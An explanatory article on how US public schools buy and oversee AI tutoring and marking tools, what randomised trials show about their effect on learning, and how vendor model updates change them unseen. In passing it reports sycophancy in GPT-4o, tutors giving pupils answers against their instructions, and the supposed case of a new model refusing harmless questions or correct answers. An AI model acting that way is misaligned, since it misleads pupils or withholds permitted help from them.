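# Accountability for AI tutoring and marking systems in public schools

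## What does a school buy when it buys an AI tutor?

An AI tutor is software that converses with a pupil about schoolwork using a language model, a program that has learned to write from large amounts of text. Most AI tutors have instructions to give hints before answers. Automated marking software takes a finished piece of work, such as an essay, and returns a score, comments or both. Public schools buy both kinds of software, usually through an education authority (a school district or state in the United States, a local authority or ministry elsewhere). Many American contracts are online because of public-records laws, so the clearest examples are American.

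*Procurement in the Age of Platforms*, a conference paper of April 2026, used purchasing records from more than 10,000 US districts to put their AI spending between 2018 and 2025 at over $2.04 billion, or $185,810 for the average district. These purchases add to the many digital tools that districts use, which averaged 2,982 per district in 2024–25 according to the education technology company Instructure (eSchool News, 2025). Sequeira (2026), in *Schools Spend Billions on AI*, reported a later Instructure count of 3,001 tools, of which pupils and teachers used four on average.

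Accountability for a system of this kind has three parts. Someone must explain what the system did and why the school was using it. Someone else must be able to impose a consequence, such as withholding payment, ending the contract or removing an official. And a pupil whom the system harmed must get a remedy, such as a corrected mark, a deleted record or money. Any of these can easily happen without the others. A district can sack a vendor while the wrong mark stays on the pupil's transcript, and a vendor can publish a frank account of a fault to customers who can do nothing about it. Accountability therefore depends largely on who controls each piece of the product and who has contracts with whom.

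### Rule-based tutors, language models and marking

Tutoring software is decades older than language models. Cognitive Tutor, a maths program that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, uses rules that its designers wrote in advance, covering the correct steps for each type of problem and common mistakes. The software compares each line a pupil enters with those rules and shows a hint that a person wrote for that situation. An official could in principle read every hint before buying the software, and the hints stay the same until the vendor edits them.

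A tutor built on a language model composes a new reply each time, so nobody has read the reply before the pupil does, and the same question can get different answers. The vendor steers the replies with written instructions and filters, which is a looser kind of control. In practice the two designs mix. Khan Academy, the American nonprofit behind the AI tutor Khanmigo, sends calculations to an ordinary calculator program and feeds the results back into the conversation out of the pupil's sight, as AI for Education's *Real Talk About GenAI Applications in Education* describes.

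Errors in marking matter more than errors in tutoring, because a pupil can ignore a bad hint or ask a teacher, whereas a bad mark can enter a record that other people rely on. Khan Academy's *Services Order for Reach Cyber Charter School*, drawn up for a Pennsylvania school for 2023–24, prohibits using Khanmigo "for assessment purposes or to make decisions about a student". But tutoring and marking are hard to keep separate. By November 2023 Khan Academy had added a feature that gives feedback on academic essays, according to THE Journal's *Khan Academy Cuts District Price of Khanmigo AI Teaching Assistant* (2023), and a teacher who has a page of feedback on every pupil's essay is close to having grades for the class.

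### One question, from the pupil's screen to the log

Suppose a 13-year-old is stuck on an equation in Khanmigo and types "why do I subtract 7?"

Before a student can type anything, her district has to give her an account. The district sends class lists to Khan Academy through a rostering service such as Clever or ClassLink, which updates school accounts as enrolment changes and has its own contract with the district. Under the copy of Khan Academy's *Data Privacy Addendum* (2025) that an Arizona district signed, the data normally include her name, date of birth, school, year group, teachers' names and district ID number.

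Her question then goes to the vendor's app, which adds text that she never sees. This includes hidden instructions that direct the model to behave as a tutor. Early versions needed extreme wording to work at all. AI for Education recorded that Khan Academy's staff wrote in capitals and warned the model that the fate of the world depended on its not giving the answer. The app also adds facts about her. Between October 2025 and April 2026, Khan Academy tested adding a summary of a student's recent right and wrong answers, the earlier skills the student has not mastered, and the student's conversations about the same skill over the past 24 hours. All three passed its test for adoption. A pre-check decides whether the question needs a "math agent", a separate AI component that verifies the algebra. A moderation system screens the exchange for unsafe content.

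A model provider, the company that runs the language model, then produces the reply. In January 2025 the addendum named one such company, OpenAI. Khan Academy now lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, OpenAI and OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other companies' models. The list shows which companies may handle pupils' data, but a parent could not tell from it which model produced a particular reply to their child. Khan Academy changes the list by editing the web page.

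The reply appears on the pupil's screen and the exchange is saved in a log. According to Khan Academy, her teacher and school administrators can read the log, and the moderation system automatically emails an alert if it flags something.

The district decides who has an account, can read the log, and can ask for the data to be deleted. Khan Academy controls the instructions, the added facts, the filters and the choice of model, while the model provider controls the model itself. The district signs a contract with Khan Academy, which signs its own with the model provider and promises the district that the provider will protect pupils' data at least as strictly as Khan Academy must. Because the district has no contract with the provider, it has no right to demand an explanation from it. The school may still have to follow the provider's rules, though. Under the Reach Cyber terms, it may not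 use Khanmigo in any way that breaches OpenAI's policies.

Khan Academy often changes the middle layer, which it controls. It ran roughly 20 substantial tests on live tutoring conversations in those six months. One moved the math agent to a faster model. Another confined the agent to the steps the pupil had already done, which by Khan Academy's own measurements halved the rate at which the tutor gave answers away. These sound like improvements, and Khan Academy deserves credit for also publishing the tests that showed no effect. But it decided on the changes alone, as the Reach Cyber contract allowed by letting it change or remove Khanmigo at any time. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* announced a larger change for summer 2026, when every partner district would get a tutor that offers help when a pupil seems to need it, instead of waiting for a question.

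The chain is shorter when a district buys directly from a model provider, because the vendor and provider are the same company. The district can question that company and sometimes gets firmer terms. Under Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Public Sector Addendum* (2026), new terms that would reduce the service's overall functionality cannot take effect during a public school's current order unless both sides agree in writing. This rule covers changes to the contract's terms, but a company can replace a model without changing them.

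### How the purchase happens

The most visible way for a district to approve an AI tutor is a vote of its elected school board. Boards pass routine business on a consent agenda, a group of items approved in a single vote without discussion, and take up other contracts as open items. The School Board of Broward County's *Khan Academy Inc* (2026) lists an agreement with Khan Academy as an open item in March 2026, although it cost the Florida district nothing. Khan Academy was supplying licences worth an estimated $450,000 for a study of the product's effectiveness in middle schools.

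Smaller purchases may never reach the school board, since boards commonly let staff spend up to a set amount without asking for approval. AI products priced per user easily fit under such limits. KQED reported that MagicSchool, a set of AI tools for teachers, cost $100 per teacher a year, so a school could cover twenty teachers for $2,000 a year.

A state can also buy an AI tutor for its schools. MeriTalk reported that New Hampshire signed a $2.3 million contract, paid for with federal pandemic relief money, that opened Khanmigo to teachers and pupils in grades 5 to 12 across the state, so local boards had no price to approve. In New York, regional bodies negotiate for many districts at once. Erie 1 BOCES's *Master License and Service Agreement* covered Khan Academy's free website from October 2021 to June 2024, with three-year renewals if both sides agreed. Khan Academy had no AI tutor when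 the parties signed the agreement, but it was selling one before the term ended.

Pilots are often free, but not always. Reach Cyber's order priced the Khanmigo portion at $24,720 for 400 pupils and ten teachers, even though the terms described it as a pilot of a product in development. The school also took on work for the vendor: surveys of staff and pupils, monthly conversations with a group of teachers, and at least two classroom observations a year.

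A school can also get AI as part of another purchase. In summer 2023, the San Diego Unified board approved a contract with the textbook publisher Houghton Mifflin in a single unanimous vote on more than 70 consent items. Voice of San Diego (2024) put the cost at about $83,000. The contract covered online hosting for the high school English curriculum, dozens of training sessions over three years, and Writable, a writing tool powered by ChatGPT that suggests grades. The board documents named Writable once and did not mention AI. The Markup's *California’s Two Biggest School Districts Botched AI deals* reports that the board learned the purchase included AI after an English teacher, Jen Roberts, told CalMatters that Writable saved her time but sometimes gave the wrong grade. Roberts spot-checked the tool's feedback and did not always read it.

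Two board members said they had not known. One of them, Richard Barrera, was not confident he would have voted for the contract had he known. The board's president, Shana Hazan, said she reads every item on every consent agenda, which suggests that closer reading would not have helped. The district promised to give members more detail about future contracts. That would probably have alerted them to Writable, but it would not alert them to software that changes after the vote. A district spokesperson could not give Voice of San Diego a full list of the AI products in use. At least eight programs had AI features, which until the past year had either been absent or not been marketed as AI. Boards do not vote on updates to software they already own. Pupils are in a worse position, because they can hardly contest the software's part in a grade if they do not know it suggested one.

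San Francisco's school district ordered ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's product for educational institutions, before its board had voted on the purchase. The order, which the district's technology officer signed on 22 January 2026, covered up to 12,000 users from 2 February. The board was not due to consider it until 10 February, and then only on the consent agenda, San Francisco Public Press reported. The price had been blacked out. According to Mission Local (2026), the board had voted on 27 January to let the superintendent redact agenda items until 72 hours before a meeting, and she appeared to have used that power.

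Members noticed the redactions and raised concerns, and the district withdrew the item. It said that the accounts were for staff and would cost the district nothing. San Francisco Public Press found that the document did not specify whether pupils could use the product and did not appear to rule it out. The claim of no cost is puzzling, since San Bernardino's school district had agreed in 2024 to pay OpenAI $19 per user a month for a similar service. At that rate, 12,000 accounts would cost about $2.7 million a year. The board was able to use its power to refuse approval because a few members closely read a list that usually passes unread. The district did not say whether it had already begun any of the work.

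### How long the contracts run, and what they cost

Most public contracts for AI tutors run for a single year. For comparison, the table includes two purchases from related markets: Wichita's maths software, recorded in CivicIQ's *Edia Math Software and PD Licenses Approved* (2026), and the state testing contract of the New Hampshire Department of Education (2024). The Garden Grove figures come from Starbridge, a service that collects public contracts.

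| Buyer | Product | Term | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach Cyber Charter School, Pennsylvania | Khanmigo and district platform | August 2023 to July 2024 | $70 per pupil, $72 per teacher | Khan Academy |
| New Hampshire | Khanmigo, grades 5–12 | To July 2025 | $2.3 million | MeriTalk |
| Garden Grove, California | Khanmigo and district platform | July 2025 to June 2026 | $10 per pupil, $117,490 in all | Starbridge |
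| Los Angeles | "Ed" chatbot | Two years, with an option on three more | $6.2 million | KQED |
| Wichita, Kansas | Edia maths software | Three years from March 2026 | $260,000 a year | CivicIQ |
| New Hampshire | State tests (Cambium) | April 2024 to June 2029 | $15.8 million | New Hampshire Department of Education |

Khanmigo's price has fallen steeply. Reach Cyber's order set a price of $60 per pupil for the tutor, discounted from $90, plus $10 for the platform. In November 2023 Khan Academy cut the district price to $35 and credited savings on computing, THE Journal reported. A district that had locked in the 2023 price for three years would have been overpaying badly by the third year.

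Three years, including any option to extend, is a sensible threshold for calling an AI tutoring contract long. Five years is normal for a state test, which is supposed to stay the same so that results can be compared, but an AI tutor changes in less than five months. By the three-year measure, Los Angeles signed an unusually long contract for the chatbot it shelved about three months after launch.

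An annual contract lets a district leave each year, though the district may know little when it has to decide. Reach Cyber's order could not run past July 2024 without a new signature. For 2026–27, Khan Academy gave most districts until 17 July to sign a renewal or lose their district tools, and it launched its redesigned platform for all users that same month. Apart from a group of early partners, districts were renewing a product their pupils had not yet used.

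## Do AI tutors improve learning?

Some AI tutors have raised test scores, but the gains in American public schools are small, and the AI may not have caused them. In the largest trial so far, struggling pupils who had Khan Academy with Khanmigo improved slightly more than other pupils. Earlier research would predict about the same gain from Khan Academy without AI. The larger gains in schools come from trials where a teacher or a human tutor ran the sessions.

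The most reliable evidence comes from randomised trials. Researchers assign a tool to pupils, classes or schools by lottery, so that the groups differ at the start only by chance, and then compare their scores. They express the difference as an effect size in standard deviations (SD), which lets them compare results from different tests. A gain of 0.1 SD moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

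### The Khanmigo trial in Tennessee

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) describe what they believe is the largest and longest trial of AI tutoring in public schools. It covered 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, during the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three year groups to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during the daily remedial maths sessions that pupils below grade level already attended. The other year groups kept their usual remedial lessons. In 14 of the schools, those lessons included other maths software, such as Waggle or IXL, but nothing with a conversational tutor.

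Pupils took a standardised maths test called MAP every term. In the first year, pupils in the Khanmigo groups gained 0.02 SD more than the others, too little to distinguish from zero. In the second year, when they practised more, the gap was 0.084 SD. Over both years it averaged 0.062 SD a year, with a margin of error from just below zero to about 0.13. Oreopoulos and Low also preregistered the state maths test as a main outcome, but those results were not yet available in August 2026. The state results matter because Khan Academy uses MAP scores to choose each pupil's exercises, so a gain on MAP could partly reflect practice that resembles the test.

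The trial cannot separate the effect of Khanmigo from that of the rest of Khan Academy, since the pupils got both together. Other evidence suggests that the AI added little. An earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo estimated a gain of 0.0047 SD per hour of practice, rising to 0.0086 in the classrooms that used the time best. The Tennessee figure, 0.0072, falls between the two. Khanmigo may still have helped, because the earlier study found lower returns for weaker pupils, and the pupils in this trial were weaker. But close supervision could explain their gains just as well.

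Pupils also made little use of the tutor. In the second year 96% of them messaged it at least once, but the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days. In sessions where pupils made a mistake, when a tutor ought to be most useful, the median pupil sent a message 17% of the time. Of about 94,000 messages, 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's own questions, 24% were clicks on ready-made prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or any reasoning. One pupil asked for the answer, saying there was no point in trying again after getting the question wrong.

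At about $15 per pupil a year, the package could still be a good buy. Intensive human tutoring produces gains of 0.2 to 0.4 SD a year but costs several thousand dollars per pupil. However, a district that buys Khanmigo because of this trial is in effect buying practice software, and should compare its price with that of other practice software.

### Why Khan Academy's founder cites 0.14

Sal Khan, the founder and chief executive of Khan Academy, argued in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that 0.06 and 0.08 understate the gain, and told readers to anchor on 0.14 SD, another figure from the same paper. He reported all three figures and acknowledged that pupils seldom used Khanmigo.

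The two lower figures measure the effect of being assigned the product, which researchers call the intent-to-treat effect. They compare all the remedial pupils in the year groups randomly assigned Khanmigo with all those in the year groups that were not, including pupils who later stopped using it. Many did stop, often because their scores rose and they left remedial maths. By spring 2026, about four in ten of the assigned pupils had left.

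The 0.14 figure is an estimate of the effect of a full year in the sessions. In the second year, assigned pupils were in remedial maths for about 61% of their terms, and dividing the assignment effect of 0.084 by 0.61 gives about 0.14. This is a standard calculation, but it assumes that the program helps pupils only while they attend. If the pupils who left kept some of the benefit, the true figure for participants is below 0.14.

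Khan drew the opposite conclusion, that the figure could have been higher had the successful pupils stayed. He also mistakenly described it as a comparison of the pupils who remained for the whole second year. Oreopoulos and Low warn against that comparison because pupils leave when they improve, so those who remain in the Khanmigo groups are increasingly the ones Khanmigo has helped least. But when the researchers ran a version of it to check their results for each term, the gain barely changed, from 0.040 to 0.039 SD.

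The 0.14 figure also does not measure the effect of using the AI tutor, because a pupil who attended every session and never opened the chat would count as a full participant.

A district deciding whether to buy should use the assignment effect, because it pays for licences before it knows which pupils will attend, lose interest or move on. In Tennessee that effect was about 0.06 SD a year, so a district that planned on 0.14 would expect more than twice as much. Most contracts for AI tutors run for one year, so a new buyer should also consider the first-year result of 0.02, although the difference between the two years could be due to chance. The 0.14 estimate suits narrower decisions, such as whether to offer a session place to a pupil who is likely to attend all year. Khan is right that a control group with its own software is a demanding comparison, but that applies equally to all three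 figures.

Estimates of the effect of active use can be much less reliable than this one, which at least starts from a lottery. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports on Goblins, an AI maths tutor available to about 6,000 middle school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, in 2025–26. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who used it less or never. But nobody assigned pupils to use it more, so those who did may have been keener pupils who would have done better anyway.

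### The same software with and without AI

To find out what the AI itself adds, researchers have to give some pupils the same software without it. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did this with more than 6,000 middle school pupils in the same Tennessee county. The pupils used NUMI, a maths practice platform built for research. At login, the platform randomly assigned each pupil to practise with or without an AI tutor that gives guidance but not answers. It also randomly assigned some pupils to a mastery rule, which required them to get three questions in a row right before moving on. The pupils practised for one lesson in March 2026 and took a short test about a week later.

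Pupils with the AI tutor worked more slowly and finished about one question fewer in the first exercise, but they were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake. A week later, among pupils under the mastery rule, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the question that matched their first exercise. They did no better on the equivalent question from a topic they had not practised. The three-point gain is only marginally significant and may be noise.

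The mastery rule made pupils attempt between four and five more questions in the first exercise and raised the share who got three in a row right by 29 percentage points, but without the AI it produced no clear gain a week later. Oreopoulos and his co-authors suggest that the rule gives pupils a reason to use the tutor properly, because a pupil who copies one answer still has to solve the next question alone. This explanation fits the results, though one lesson is a short test of it.

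### Tutors that pupils hardly opened

NUMI put its tutor beside the exercise in a supervised lesson. When pupils have to log on to a separate program, they may hardly use it. *Access is Not Enough* (2026), by Carly Robinson and colleagues at Stanford, covers two randomised trials of an AI reading tutor in elementary schools. About 350 pupils took part, according to *Study: Giving Kids Access to AI Tutors Doesn’t Mean They’ll Use Them*. Some worked alone, and others had a person beside them to encourage them and fix technical problems. The helpers were after-school staff in one district and middle school pupils who read well in the other.

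Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* reports that pupils working alone with an AI tutor averaged about two minutes a week in the after-school program and five in class. Human helpers raised these averages to about three and almost ten minutes. The goal was two 30-minute sessions a week, and the vendor's minimum for improvement was 30 minutes a week. Nearly half the pupils assigned to work alone never logged on, although they had time set aside for it.

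Reading scores in the two groups did not differ. Schools cannot conclude from this whether the tutor teaches reading, because every pupil in the trials had access to it and hardly any used it enough. Robinson told Chalkbeat that the researchers "never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out", where dosage means how much a pupil uses a product, usually in minutes a week.

Pupils commonly use education technology less than its makers recommend. Barshay cites a rule of thumb that only about 5% use a product as recommended. *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that in a Utah evaluation of Amira, a widely sold AI reading tutor, 249 of 8,036 at-risk pupils, about 3%, met the recommended time. The at-risk pupils who used Amira outperformed similar pupils who did not, but this result is of little use to a district if it depends on pupils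 being keen enough to log on. Encouragingly, half of the Goblins pupils reached two problems a week, though only 6% used it for half an hour a week.

### Trials with an adult in charge

Two trials by Google researchers kept a teacher or tutor closely involved, and both had better results. The first tested LearnLM, a model Google trained for teaching, on Eedi, a British maths platform. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports the trial, which enrolled 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 from five UK secondary schools. Pupils who got a question wrong received either a ready-made hint or a live text chat. About half of the chats were with a human tutor. In the rest, LearnLM drafted each message and a human tutor approved, edited or rewrote it before the pupil saw it.

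Pupils corrected their mistake 93% of the time after a chat with LearnLM, 91% after a chat with a human tutor and 65% after a hint. The more telling measure was the first question of the next topic, which pupils answered correctly 66.2% of the time after LearnLM, 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a hint. The 5.5-point gap between LearnLM and the human tutors is uncertain, with a range from −1.4 to +12.4 points.

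The tutors accepted about three-quarters of LearnLM's drafts with little or no change, and a later review of 3,617 drafted messages found five factual errors and nothing harmful. The tutors' most common reason for editing was pace, because LearnLM kept drafting probing questions after pupils had understood and wanted to move on. Some pupils lost interest. The trial therefore supports using AI to assist tutors, but it gives little guidance to a school that plans to let pupils use the model unsupervised.

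The second trial, reported in *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team at Google and Fab AI, 2026), randomised 48 maths classes in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 pupils. Half of the classes used Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini chatbot, in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Pupils worked in pairs on a shared device. The teacher set the goals, wrote the opening questions and led a discussion at the end. Teachers in the other classes got the same training but taught as usual.

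Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 SD higher, which would move a pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The margin of error runs from 0.03 to 0.49. Average use was about 15 hours, and 69% of pupils reached the requested 12 hours. The researchers presented 0.258 SD as their main result, but they also estimated the effect of completing 12 hours at 0.38 SD, using the same kind of scaling that produced Khan's 0.14.

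A school elsewhere has several reasons to expect less. The classes that used Gemini also got devices, pair work and newly structured lessons, so the results reflect all of these changes together. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, and a tutor may add more where ordinary lessons are weaker. Google ran the trial of its own product, although a separate organisation wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry gives 1,637 pupils at the final test and 1,423 in the balanced panel, so a sizeable minority lacked complete results. Pupils who were already good at maths gained most, so the tutor might widen gaps between pupils.

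### Universities: one large loss and one large gain

The worst result comes from the University of Maryland, where Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomised 30 instructors with 2,379 students in autumn 2025 for *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Half of the instructors gave their students a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that drew on the course materials. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower in classes with the chatbot, and participation in online coursework was 0.90 SD lower. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, but this estimate is less certain. Students who were the first in their family to attend university lost more than twice as much as others.

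Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, objects that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the chatbot, and 40% of those used it in only one session. It is hard to believe that these students account for the whole 0.29 SD loss, because they would have had to lose an average of about 1.9 SD, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. Perhaps having an official chatbot changed how instructors taught, or made students more willing to use other AI tools. With 15 instructors in each group, a few harsh graders could also have produced some of the difference.

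The chatbot in the trial was also closer to an answer machine than a tutor. It had a mode that guides students towards an answer, but only two instructors had switched it on by the end of term. The university still deserves some credit because its provost asked for the trial before offering the chatbot to all 40,000 students, which few buyers do.

By contrast, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 SD where instructors had designed the AI tools for their own courses. The trial measured learning mostly with supervised pen-and-paper exams, in which students could not use AI. Instructors who build a tool into a course have presumably also decided how students should use it, whereas most of the Maryland instructors left theirs on its default setting.

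| Product and place | Compared with | Typical use | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo, Tennessee | Usual remedial maths, often with other software | 30 minutes of practice a week | +0.06 SD a year | Oreopoulos and Low |
| NUMI, Tennessee | Same software without AI | One lesson | About +3 points on one practised question, under the mastery rule | Oreopoulos and colleagues |
| AI reading tutor, two US districts | Same tutor with a human helper | 2 to 10 minutes a week | No difference in reading scores | *Access is Not Enough* |
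| LearnLM on Eedi, UK | Human tutors alone | Short chats after a mistake | +5.5 points on the next topic (range includes zero) | *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* |
| Gemini, Sierra Leone | Usual lessons | About 15 hours in all | +0.26 SD | *Teaching with Gemini* |
| Course chatbot, Maryland | Courses without it | 15% of students ever used it | −0.37 SD in grades, same-course sections | Liu and colleagues |

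### Supervision, time and withheld answers

The strongest evidence is for supervision, though some of it comes from a trial that was not about AI. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) studied 83 government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh, India, all of which already had Khan Academy. Schools chosen at random also got a staff member whose only job was to keep the internet connection up, protect the weekly practice time and supervise the pupils. Use rose from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week, and maths scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks. Both groups had the same software, so the whole gain came from the extra staff.

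Stanford's human helpers, by contrast, added only one to four minutes a week, probably because they had no authority over the timetable. The Indian staff and the teachers in Sierra Leone could make sure a lesson took place, whereas a helper who sits beside a pupil can do little if the session never happens.

Time on task also matters, but it is not enough. In the NUMI trial, the mastery rule alone led to far more practice but no clear learning gains. In Tennessee, pupils who mastered more skills gained more, and time spent made no further difference once researchers accounted for the number of skills mastered.

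The case for AI tutors that withhold answers rests largely on a trial in Turkish high schools that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. They randomly assigned pupils to practise maths with open access to GPT-4, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or without AI. Both AI groups did better during practice. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the open version did worse than those who had practised without AI. Pupils who had used the hint version avoided that harm but did no better than those who had practised without AI. The trial therefore supports withholding answers as a protection, but it does not show that a tutor that withholds them teaches more than ordinary practice.

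Later findings are less consistent. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students a textbook alone, a textbook with unlimited access to an AI tutor, or a textbook with a tutor they could use only after reading on their own. Access to the tutor raised exam scores by 0.23 SD on average, and students with unlimited access did better than those who had to read first. A study of 199 American college students found that immediate answers with explanations worked better than a chatbot that offered encouragement and hints first. These were adults, some with a paid exam ahead of them. A 13-year-old in a compulsory remedial class has less reason to read an explanation once the answer is on the screen, so schools should be cautious about dropping hints on this evidence.

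The fullest survey of the field is a November 2026 review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford, which counts 52 strong causal papers on generative AI in education. Of these, 42 concern tools for students. Most of the student studies added since the previous edition, in March, took place in universities. Only five were in American schools, up from none in the March edition. The review concludes that AI seems more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when it does the work for them, but that neither use improves learning consistently. It found no evidence yet on whether gains last long term.

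The review covers papers published up to June 2026, so it leaves out the Khanmigo and Maryland trials. Including them would make the American evidence look slightly worse. Susanna Loeb, one of the reviewers, told Jacobson that there was no solid research showing that AI tutoring can work at scale in the United States. The Tennessee trial does not change that assessment, because its pupils did so little tutoring.

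### What a trial shows once the model has changed

Each of these trials tested one version of a product, and vendors keep changing their products. To judge whether a result still applies, a buyer first needs to know which version the researchers tested.

Nobody outside Khan Academy can tell which model or models pupils used in the Khanmigo trial. Oreopoulos and Low do not name the model for either year, and they mention GPT-4 only in connection with its launch in 2023. Khan Academy added model providers after January 2025 and ran its 20 or so live tests in the trial's second year, so pupils may have talked to several models. The only product change that Oreopoulos and Low record during the trial came on 29 January 2026, when Khan Academy made the tutor open by itself shortly after the page loaded.

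The missing information matters less here because the gain probably came from the practice exercises, which would work the same way with a different model behind the chat. A more capable model might not have helped either, since the median pupil did not write to it on most days. A change of model is more likely to affect results that depend on the conversation itself, like the one on Eedi.

Google's papers disclose more about this. On 18 November 2025, six weeks into the trial in Sierra Leone, Google updated Gemini from 2.5 Pro to 3.0 Pro, which pupils used for the last three weeks. The researchers tested pupils only at the beginning and the end, so the gain of 0.258 SD reflects both models, and nobody can work out how much each contributed. They defend this as realistic, since any classroom would have used the latest version. That is a fair argument for a trial of how schools use AI, but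 a later buyer may get neither model.

The Eedi trial shows how quickly a tested model can be replaced. It ran in May and June 2025 with LearnLM, but by the time the paper came out in December, Google had built LearnLM's teaching abilities into Gemini. The paper advises anyone repeating the trial to use Gemini 2.5 Pro instead, but the Gemini app had moved to 3.0 Pro a month before the paper came out.

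Rerunning a trial after each update would not solve the problem either, because school trials are too imprecise. The estimated effects for the two years in Tennessee were 0.02 and 0.084 SD, and the researchers could not rule out that this fourfold difference was due to chance. If a new model had halved or doubled Khanmigo's effect between those years, an 18-school trial would probably not have detected the change.

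Comparing models directly is more promising. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to AI tutors with different underlying models and settings, to human tutors or to no tutoring, and measured how much they learned for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. It added new AI tutors as they became available. Overall, AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. The participants were mostly aged 18 to 23, so the results are weak evidence about schoolchildren, but the method would work in schools. A vendor could randomly assign pupils to the old or new model and compare how well they later answer questions without help. None of the school trials described here made this comparison.

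Khan Academy has replaced the version of Khanmigo that Oreopoulos and Low studied with the redesigned one, which offers help unasked. This is a sensible response to the trial's main finding, and the NUMI result gives it modest support. But when Khan Academy made the tutor open by default in January 2026, the researchers detected no change in how often pupils wrote to it. The redesign goes much further than opening the tutor by default, and no randomised trial has yet tested whether pupils learn more from it.

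## What changes when a vendor updates the model?

An update can change how an AI tutor explains a problem, how readily it gives away answers, which questions it refuses and which buttons appear on the pupil's screen. For a school, a model update is any change to the model, its instructions or its filters that can alter what pupils see. Schools seldom hear about updates because the model provider notifies its customer, the vendor, which may not tell schools.

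### New weights under the same name

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. A developer can train a model further and release the new weights under the old name. GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, kept its name through five major updates in its first year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

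Vendors that reach a model through a developer service can usually choose whether to receive updates automatically. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, which hosts OpenAI's models, a vendor can let Azure move its product to each new default version, let Azure move it only when the current version expires, or refuse automatic moves. Google Cloud says that some of its short model names are aliases that always lead to the latest stable version, so a vendor that uses one gets the new model whenever Google releases it.

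The vendor therefore decides when the model changes, though it may do so only by an engineer leaving a setting alone. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default, but the notice goes to the vendor rather than the school. A pupil might notice longer replies or more praise, but most would notice nothing because the tutor words its replies differently every time. Engineers use the term behavioural drift for a change over time in how a product responds to the same input.

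The usual protection is version pinning, which fixes a product to one named model version until the buyer or vendor chooses to change it. It works only while the provider keeps that version running.

### Forced retirement

Providers retire old models on a published schedule. Under its *Model deprecations* policy, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, posts the retirement date online and emails customers who are using the model. After that date, requests to the model fail. On Azure, a product stops working when its model is retired if the vendor has refused automatic moves to a replacement. To keep pupils from seeing an error message, vendors in practice choose a replacement in time, and pupils return to a tutor that may be wordier or less patient with wrong answers.

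OpenAI's policy sets a longer minimum of six months for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require less. Yet on 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for developers three months later, on 14 January 2027, and gave no reason for the short notice. It recommends one replacement, GPT-6 Luna, for both models and their cheaper "mini" versions. A vendor that used a mini model for quick hints and a full one for harder questions could end up using the same model for both. Vendors that trained custom versions of GPT-4o on their own tutoring conversations will lose those too, and from 6 January they will not be able to make new ones through OpenAI's self-service system.

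Testing a replacement in advance is also difficult because the recommended successor can change. OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-5 for developers on 11 December 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as its successor, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. A vendor that had spent the summer testing GPT-5.6 Sol would have had a few weeks to decide whether to start again. Retirement also makes research hard to repeat. The chatbot in the University of Maryland trial ran on GPT-4o, which will soon be unavailable to researchers through OpenAI's standard service.

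### Instructions, settings and filters

The vendor can edit the tutor's hidden instructions at any time without telling anyone. Khan Academy halved the rate at which Khanmigo gave answers away by changing these instructions, and pupils may well have noticed that the tutor had become less willing to help. A new model can make such edits necessary. Anthropic lists better instruction-following as a common improvement in newer models, so a new model might take the dire warnings in Khan Academy's early instructions too literally and refuse to confirm even a correct answer.

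Some updates remove a setting that the vendor relied on. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject any custom value for "temperature", which controls how much a model's wording varies between attempts. A vendor that had lowered it to make its tutor more uniform loses that option when it moves to one of these models.

Filters change in the same way. In October 2025, after giving notice in April, OpenAI shut down its older text-moderation models, which developers used to flag harmful messages. Vendors using them had to switch to a different moderation model or build their own. After such a change, a tutor might refuse a pupil's question about the murders in *Macbeth* that it answered the week before. Where the filter also alerts staff, a stricter one sends more emails and a looser one sends fewer, which a teacher could easily mistake for a drop in harmful messages.

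### New features, on by default

Vendors also add features to products that schools have already approved. When Google added practice tests to its Gemini chatbot, users of all ages who already had the Gemini app got them automatically. Administrators could use their existing controls for the app, but Google did not ask them first. A school that approves the app in effect approves whatever Google adds later, unless someone watches the announcements.

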